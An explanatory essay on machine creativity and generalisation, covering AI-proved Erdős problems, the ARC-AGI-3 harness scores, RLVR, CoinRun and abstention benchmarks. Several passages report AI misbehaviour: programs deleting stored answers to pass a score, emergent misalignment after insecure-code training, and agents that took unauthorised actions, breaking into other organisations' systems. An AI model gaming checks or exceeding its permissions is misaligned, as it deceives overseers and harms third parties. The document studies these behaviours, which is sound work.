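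In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that month that OpenAI had warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. By 29 October Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of results on the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release. Epoch AI links to the Lean proofs for the solutions from that release, so anyone can rerun the check. Experts still have to read the manuscripts that lack a formal proof to check them.

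Formalising the rest could take a great deal of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

### Whether the evaluator already contains the answer

The table separates what people supplied in each case from what they did not foresee.

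| Case | Representation | Evaluator | Data | Not foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | 1,800 bits that configure 100 cells | Difference in output voltage | None | Effects between unconnected cells |
| Radio | Switch settings for ten transistors | Strength and frequency of the output | None | Circuit-board tracks as an aerial |
| Elbow-walking robot | Controls for a simulated body | Speed, for each pattern of foot contact | None | Any gait with no foot on the ground |
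| GenProg | Program code | Match with stored answers | The faulty program | Deleting the answers |
| AlphaEvolve | Program code | Correctness and number of multiplications | The models' training data | The search program and the 48-step method |
| GPT-6 Astra | Lean proofs | Lean checker and a formal statement | Training data and 476,000 mathematics papers | The arguments and, for two problems, which way the answer would go |

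A critic can reply that people defined success in every row, so the search only had to meet their standard. Evaluators do take a lot of human work. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1, which gave no credit for small improvements. He also had to tune *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input scored zero. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Dembski and Marks would count work like this as active information, and someone who keeps adjusting a score until one particular answer appears has supplied much of that answer.

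People can often recognise a solution without being able to produce one. Lean's kernel checks every theorem by the same rules, so the only part specific to a problem is its statement, and the benchmark accepts either a proof or a disproof. Stating a problem precisely is not enough to solve it. Erdős posed a conjecture that he did not settle himself, and a machine later settled it.

The evaluator can even include the best possible result without revealing how to reach it. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, built a system that evolves optimisation programs, which look for the lowest value of a function. If a program starts at the value *f*₀ and ends at *f*ₜ, and *f*\* is the lowest possible value, its score is:

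(*f*₀ − *f*ₜ)/(*f*₀ − *f*\*)

The designers have to know the best value for every test function in advance, but they did not write the optimisation programs that the system produced.

The radio and the deleted files pose another problem for the critic, because in both cases the evaluator's definition of success differed from the designers'. Each search was limited to what its evaluator rewarded, but the designers had not realised what that was.

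The critic is right that none of these systems chose its own problem. Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them", and cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right lemma, or intermediate result, than to prove it. A model that proves an open conjecture has to find some lemmas itself, since the benchmark supplies only the final statement. People still decided which conjectures were worth proving, but that limits the systems' goals, while the confinement claim is about their options.

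The data column supports a stronger objection. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found the solutions in published papers. No proof of any of the 68 problems was known in August 2026, so GPT-6 Astra could not have copied a whole proof, but it may have taken many of the ideas from its training data or from the papers it had access to. Thompson's search started from random bits, so it had no such source. Telling two tones apart is much easier than disproving a conjecture of Erdős, but the circuit is clearer evidence that a search can find something no person had thought of.

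## How learned systems generalise beyond their training

A system that learns from examples, as GPT-6 Astra did, may also handle cases beyond them. The learned sorter from the first section, which was trained only on lists of up to twenty numbers, might sort a list of fifty correctly or scramble it. Either way, its designers did not write down what it should do.

### Why the examples leave the behaviour open

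A much smaller learned system might read ten switches, each on or off, and answer yes or no. The switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings. The designers train the system on 1,000 of them until it gets every one right. There are 2²⁴ ways to answer the remaining 24, so about 16.8 million functions fit all the examples. For each of those 24 settings, half of these functions give yes and half give no. If all the functions were equally likely, the examples would provide no information about the other 24 settings, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.

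The code doesn't determine the answers either, because the same multiplications and additions compute different functions with different parameters. The function that training produces also depends on the network's design, its starting parameters and the algorithm that adjusts them. The trained parameters then determine every answer, but the designers chose neither those parameters nor the answers to cases they left out of the training data.

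Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, describe one way in which training favours some functions over others. If training moves the parameters only slightly, from θ₀ to θ, the network's output for an input *x* is roughly:

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The first term is the output before training. The gradient, ∇*f*, measures how strongly that output responds to a small change in each parameter. The network therefore behaves like a linear model built from features it already had. Researchers call this lazy training. The network quickly learns anything those features express well but may need far more data for everything else. When training moves the parameters further, the network can develop new features.

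Training may produce a different function from the one the designers wanted. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that image classifiers often rely on textures. A network that recognises cats by their fur can fit a set of photographs as well as one that recognises them by their shape, but the two will classify a hairless cat differently.

### Situations that nobody has met

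Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations it has not met before. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations neither the system nor its developers have met.

Developers can build their own knowledge into a system, so a problem that is new to the system may not be new to them in any important way. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in human intelligence tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developers have really solved the test, because they know the type of puzzle in advance and can write its solution into the program.

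He also describes degrees of generalisation:

| Degree | What the system handles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | A sorting routine with a proof that it is correct |
| Local | New cases from a familiar range | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations within a wide category of tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
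| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

Counting sort works on countless lists its author never saw, but on this account it does not generalise, because the proof of its correctness already covers all of them.

If "supplied" means foreseen, the confinement claim comes close to denying that machines can achieve developer-aware generalisation. Developers can hardly have foreseen a system's response to a situation they have never met. They may have foreseen how the system would find a response, but Turing's child machine showed that this is different from foreseeing the response itself.

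### How ARC-AGI-3 tests for it

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Its third version consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

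The foundation tried to make each game new to AI developers as well as to their models. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept another 110 private, whose mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. The designers also compared the games with each other, and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

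The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical human completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is:

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 1 per cent, not 10. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the total is:

*E* = (*S*₁ + 2*S*₂ + 3*S*₃ + 4*S*₄ + 5*S*₅)/15

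A model that completes the first three levels at human speed scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. At half that speed it scores 10 per cent. Being very fast on some levels cannot make up for leaving others unfinished. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. A model would score about that by completing only the easy first level of every game, using three to four times as many actions as a person. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The previous record was 7.8 per cent.

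In September GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, a kind of scaffold. These two differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next:

- The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. It works in the same way for every company's models.
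- The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into shorter ones, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

On the Standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only its written notes. This loss affects its score more than the amount of reasoning it does at each move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the setting ARC Prize labels as no reasoning effort, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

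TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that retained reasoning and condensed histories greatly helped GPT-5.6 Sol too. The fair comparison is between the models' scores with the Standard harness, where the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent is still a very large improvement.

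People can add their own intelligence to the result through a harness. In an early test, a harness that researchers had written with some of the public games in mind raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0.0 on another. But the Provider Adapter contains no strategies for these games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all users and were not developed for the benchmark, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of its format.

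GPT-6 Astra also did some self-programming. When it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze-like game, then added others to handle combat and moving guards. Another program checked its predictions against what happened. On the Provider Adapter, without those tools, it used fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels.

It is harder to say whether this was developer-aware generalisation. OpenAI's developers had presumably never seen the private games, but by September they had known the format for months. A company can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which turns a test of broad generalisation into one of local generalisation. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 means green, although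 the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

The Decoder raises the same doubt about Opus 5, the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private set of puzzle games by another researcher, Guanghan Ning. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on similar games could explain these results, but they don't prove that it happened.

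GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that a learned system can work out the rules and goals of games it has not seen, without being told them. It is weaker evidence about kinds of task its developers had not thought of. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

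In the paper that introduced the games, the foundation also argued that reasoning models work well only where the base model already knows the subject and answers can be checked exactly. Developers build these models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The base model, which has learned to predict text, attempts a problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that a checker marks as correct.

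Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new. It might only make the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. To separate the two, they compare models on pass@*k*, the chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 per cent, so its pass@256 is about 92 per cent. A user who asks once will probably conclude that the problem is beyond the model, even though 256 attempts would probably produce a correct answer.

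Now suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first chance to 80 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1 to 40 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from 92 to 50 per cent. The trained model is far more useful, although it can solve fewer problems.

#### The case for selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual problems. They compared several base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR. The trained versions did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about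 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

A model can guess the answer to a mathematics problem, and more attempts make a lucky guess more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. Programming problems provide a further check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

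They also measured how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model. For an answer of *T* tokens (words or parts of words) *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the perplexity is:

PPL = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | problem and earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 2 means that the base model gave the tokens a probability of one half on average, using the geometric mean. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the answers the base model was most likely to give. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contained the lines of reasoning in the trained model's answers.

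This test is much weaker than the pass@*k* comparison. It used only two problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even when a few crucial tokens are very unlikely. For example, the base model might give a probability of 1 to all but three tokens in a 1,000-token answer, and a probability of 0.001 to each of those three. The answer's perplexity would be only 1.02, yet the base model would produce it once in a billion attempts.

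Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise pass@*k* well above the base model's at every number of attempts, so the measure can detect an expansion when one occurs. The contrast also suggests why RLVR might not produce one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that distillation supplies solutions from outside, while ordinary RLVR mostly changes how likely the model is to produce solutions it already samples.

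This bias arises because training usually has no correct attempt to reinforce when the model rarely solves a problem. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts, which is a common number, all eight fail about 92 per cent of the time. At least one attempt is almost always correct if the model solves the problem half the time.

#### What "already present" can mean

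A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small. In that sense, every solution is present in every base model, just as every program is present in a general-purpose programming language. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed given an astronomical number of attempts, but their claim is about realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand.

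The difference between selecting abilities a model already has and adding new ones can be one of degree. Suppose a solution needs twenty correct choices and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is about 0.02 per cent. If training raises the success rate for each choice to 95 per cent, the model succeeds on 36 per cent of single attempts. Training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before.

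#### The case for addition

In experiments on composing skills, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model to apply simple functions to strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might drop its first letter. Applying them in turn changes "cat" to "tac" and then to "ac". The researchers invented the task so that the model could not have met it in its earlier training.

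After reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, the model could handle pairs it had not practised and chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects. In their blog post of the same title, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that studies using pass@*k* found no new skills because they tested tasks the base model already did well.

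Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 5, for example, (3 + 5) × 2 makes 16. They recorded the structure of each solution as a tree to see whether models were combining operations in new ways or only writing longer answers, which pass@*k* alone would not have shown. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers and used tree shapes not seen in training. The models learned balanced trees, such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), before deep lopsided ones, and some of the lopsided shapes remained difficult.

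Some experiments on composition had worse results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a qualitatively new strategy.

#### Results from 2026

Two papers suggest that models get better at combining skills when they are trained on tasks that require it. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, and trained models on the pairs. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent after training on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*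 (2026) reports that training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills might not be enough for composed tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees with Yuan and colleagues on one point. Its model had learned the separate skills from worked examples before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to problems with three to five parts if those examples included some two-part problems, but brought no improvement if they included none.

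The disagreement may arise from differences in how often models succeed before reinforcement learning starts, since a model can't be rewarded for combining two skills if it never does so correctly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 per cent accuracy. Training first on composed examples brought the model to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 per cent with half the budget of the failed attempt.

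Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, challenge the use of falling pass@*k*, the chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* attempts, as evidence that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

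They then looked for gains that the average might hide. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more went from solvable to unsolvable. The gains are suggestive, but a model that solves a problem in 0.1 per cent of attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

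Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence in another experiment, where they updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts. With no successes to reinforce, each update could only make the failed attempts less likely, pushing the model towards different ones. On difficult benchmarks, its pass@256 rose above the base model's. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend the range of problems a model solves in a realistic number of attempts, even if the standard recipe usually narrows that range.

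Nguyen and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides using a system small enough to control all of its training. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Practice on the common digits reduced pass@*k*, while practice on the rare ones raised it at first but later lowered it as the network became worse at recognising the common digits. Networks that started reinforcement learning from random parameters showed no such decline.

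Recognising digits is very different from solving mathematics problems, but the researchers also found signs of lazy training in language models. After RLVR, the linear formula given earlier often described the models well, and their internal features had hardly changed. On this account, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model in subjects it already knows. In unfamiliar subjects the model has less to forget, and long training on hard problems can expand what it solves. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prolonged training had this effect. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar view, that new behaviour is most likely near the edge of what the base model can do.

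This dispute matters less to the confinement claim than it might seem. Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, they have shown that the base model limits the trained one, not that the designers do. Nobody listed the solutions a base model can produce, and researchers have to sample it hundreds of times to find out what they are. If Yuan and colleagues are right, a model gains new skills by combining old ones, much as a self-programming system combines its primitive actions.

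### When leaving the specification makes things worse

A system that generalises beyond its training may not do what its designers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, a learned system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that were rewarded only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

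*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, each with the coin at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned exactly the same reward on every level, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which goal its designers meant, however long it trained on such levels.

The programs that deleted stored answers or returned empty lists exploited a badly written score. The CoinRun score correctly rewarded only the coin, so the objective matched the specification, in the first section's terms. But the training data fit two goals, so the agent could have learned either.

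More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. A small amount of variety was enough, but the designers had to know what to vary. The ambiguity in CoinRun is easy to see once someone has pointed it out, but training data drawn from a large part of the internet may contain many similar ambiguities that nobody has noticed.

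In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and others made this widely known in 2025, when they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, although the training examples contained no such answers. The examples were consistent with learning either to write bad code in particular or to behave badly in general.

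Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why the effect is stronger on some questions than on others. They found that a model's internal activity while processing each test question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions. Both findings suggest that how the damage spreads depends on what the model had learned earlier as well as on the new examples. The researchers also tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, but none clearly improved general behaviour while teaching the task equally well.

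Systems can also go beyond what their operators permit. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions during testing, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems.

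## How a machine can tell what it does not know

A sorter trained only on lists of up to twenty numbers would be much safer if it could flag a list of fifty as unfamiliar. The blindness claim implies that no such system can do this. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes metacognition as a loop in which monitoring guides control. For a single question, monitoring means producing a signal of uncertainty, and control means comparing that signal with a threshold to decide whether to answer, abstain, search or ask for more information. A system can fail because it has no signal, the threshold is badly set, or the signal never affects what it does.

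### McCarthy's robots

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth project, wanted robots to work out by explicit reasoning that they did not know something. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he wrote that a robot will often have to conclude that it cannot answer a question from the information in its memory and must look elsewhere.

*Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, his book review of the same year, gives the example of a robot that stores everything it believes as sentences of logic. The robot can establish that it knows someone's telephone number by finding or deriving it. To establish that it does not know the number, it has to show that no chain of reasoning from its beliefs leads to it. This is harder because contradictory beliefs imply every sentence, including every possible telephone number, so proving that one sentence does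 not follow also proves that the beliefs are consistent. Gödel's theorem prevents a system from proving its own consistency entirely from within (a later section explains why).

McCarthy's solution was to prove the weaker claim that, if the robot's beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them. Suppose the robot knows Mary's address and job, and nothing it believes connects either to her telephone number. In any situation where all its beliefs are true and her number ends in 1, changing only the last digit to 2 leaves them all true. The beliefs are compatible with both numbers and therefore imply neither, so the robot can conclude that it needs to ask.

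McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, also wrote formulas for what a machine knows about its own monitoring. In the first of these, the machine knows that it will notice whenever its battery is low. In the second, perhaps because a sensor is broken, it knows that it might not:

Knows(Machine, ∀*s*′ (LowBattery(*s*′) → Aware(LowBattery(*s*′))), *s*)

Knows(Machine, ¬∀*s*′ (LowBattery(*s*′) → Aware(LowBattery(*s*′))), *s*)

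Only a machine with the working sensor can infer from the absence of a warning that its battery is fine.

McCarthy used "consciousness" to mean the part of a robot's memory that holds the sentences in current use, which is close to access consciousness. In a version of the 1995 paper that he revised until 2002, he added that if the advocates of qualia (the felt qualities of experience) are right, robots apparently won't need qualia to behave as people do.

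He acknowledged in 1995 that no existing program had all the self-knowledge he described. His method also requires beliefs to be written as explicit sentences. A language model spreads what it has learned across billions of parameters, so it has no list of beliefs to check and needs a signal that comes in degrees instead.

### When to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

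*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is greater than 0 only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*), so a system should answer only when its confidence exceeds that threshold.

With *L* = 3, the threshold is 3/4. At 80 per cent confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. At 70 per cent it loses 0.2, so the system should abstain. With *L* = 0, the threshold is 0, and any guess that could be right is better than abstaining.

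Searching or asking can be better than answering immediately or abstaining. If the system loses 0.1 points for a search that raises its confidence from 70 to 95 per cent, its expected score with a wrong-answer penalty of *L* = 3 rises to 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.7. But the system has to choose the right source. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't given and a web search won't find, so the system has to ask the owner.

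### Calibration and ranking

The rule works only if the system's confidence reflects how likely its answers are to be right. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives 70 per cent confidence. A system can also be good at ranking, which means it gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Liu and colleagues call this sensitivity.

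Consider two systems that each get 50 of 100 questions right:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 50% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 50% | 98% |
| Calibration | Perfect | Very poor |
| Ranking | None | Perfect |
| Score with *L* = 3 | 0, because it never answers | −100, because it always answers |

A common measure of calibration divides answers into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, use ten bands. Writing *n*ₘ for the number of answers in band *m* and *k* for the total, the expected calibration error is:

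ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*k*) |accuracy in band *m* − average confidence in band *m*|

System A has an error of 0. System B's answers all fall in the top band, where its average confidence is 98.5 per cent but its accuracy is 50 per cent, so its error is 48.5 points.

Researchers often measure ranking with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, system A scores 0.5, the same as chance, and system B scores 1.

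System B is much easier to repair. If its designers move the threshold to 98.5 per cent, the system answers exactly the 50 questions it gets right and scores 50 points. No threshold can help system A, because its confidence does not distinguish one question from another.

### Signals in language models

A language model calculates a probability for every token it might produce next, which already provides one possible signal of its confidence. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of France and no Australian city more than 0.4 as the capital of Australia, its confidence is presumably higher for France. But token probabilities also depend on wording, because a model can have high confidence in a fact and still divide its probability among several ways of stating it.

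One way round this is to ask the model whether it knows the answer and look at the probabilities of the two possible replies. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, calculate confidence as:

*D* = *P*(Yes)/(*P*(Yes) + *P*(No))

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and others in 2022, was an early study of such signals. According to Kirichenko and colleagues' summary, the right prompt could get a model to give the probability that it was correct, and these probabilities became better calibrated as models grew. The models it tested are now several generations old, so the study is evidence that the signal appeared early but little evidence of how well current models use it.

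Agreement between a model's repeated answers is another signal of whether it knows something. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. Each reply looks confident alone, but a program that compared all three could detect that the model was guessing. This method misses errors that the model repeats, as it may when it has learned a popular misconception.

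Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal activity. They record that activity as a list of numbers, *h*, on many questions and note which ones the model gets right. Training then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* so that this formula predicts success as well as possible:

*P*(right) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about accuracy and uncertainty. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

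In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a case where a model does use such information. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of internal features, active by default, that leads it to decline questions. When a question contains a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress this group and the model answers. An unfamiliar name does not activate these other features, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model made up an answer about someone it did not know, which is good evidence that these features help determine whether the model answers.

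The same mechanism can cause errors, because a model can recognise a person's name without knowing a particular fact about them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he had not written. The researchers suggested that his familiar name had switched off the model's tendency to decline to answer.

### Measuring abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out necessary information. The researchers made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or declined to answer. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions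 on which a model abstained.

Results varied from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, even between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. After further training for reasoning, two models abstained 24 per cent less on average. This happened even on mathematics, where the training had made them more accurate. One of them often invented the missing details and then solved the resulting problem.

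These figures are approximate because another language model classified which responses counted as abstaining, and its labels matched human labels only 88 per cent of the time. The newest models tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are also well behind those of 2026.

The reasoning that the models wrote before answering is more informative about blindness. It often expressed doubt, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. In these cases monitoring produced a signal that control did not use.

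Kirichenko and colleagues attribute their results to models' fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty, but their own data partly count against this. A system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the question) describing when to abstain made the models abstain more often when they should, without making them much more likely to abstain when they shouldn't. Models with no ability to tell these cases apart could not have improved in that way. However, the prompt listed the kinds of question to look for, so people had done some of the monitoring for the models.

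AwarenessBench tests what its designers call the knowledge boundary. A model answers a difficult question, mostly in science, and then has to say Yes or No to whether it knows how to solve the problem. The score is the share of questions on which the two agree:

*s* = (right and Yes + wrong and No)/*k*

This score can be misleading. If a model gets 10 per cent of the questions right and always says No, it scores 90 per cent without distinguishing the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

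Li and colleagues tested 18 models and 36 people. The lowest-scoring group of people did 50.6 per cent better than the median model on self-awareness, the category that includes the knowledge boundary. For people, the category had only one other task, recognising one's own writing, and the researchers fixed the human score on it at 100 per cent because it had proved too easy in a pilot test. The gap therefore doesn't show that people are that much better at knowing what they know.

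### Separating knowledge from a habit of saying Yes

Park and colleagues designed a measure that a constant answer cannot inflate. They ask a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, ask the model whether it knows the answer. Let *H* be the share of its right answers for which it says Yes, and *F* the share of its wrong answers for which it says Yes. Their measure is:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

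The function Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. If a model outputs Yes equally often whether it is right or wrong, *d*′ is 0. Park and colleagues treat a *d*′ of 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect.

The percentages they report for two commercial models work out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
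| Right, says Yes | 899 | 786 |
| Right, says No | 28 | 146 |
| Wrong, says Yes | 65 | 36 |
| Wrong, says No | 8 | 32 |
| *d*′ | 0.68 | 0.95 |

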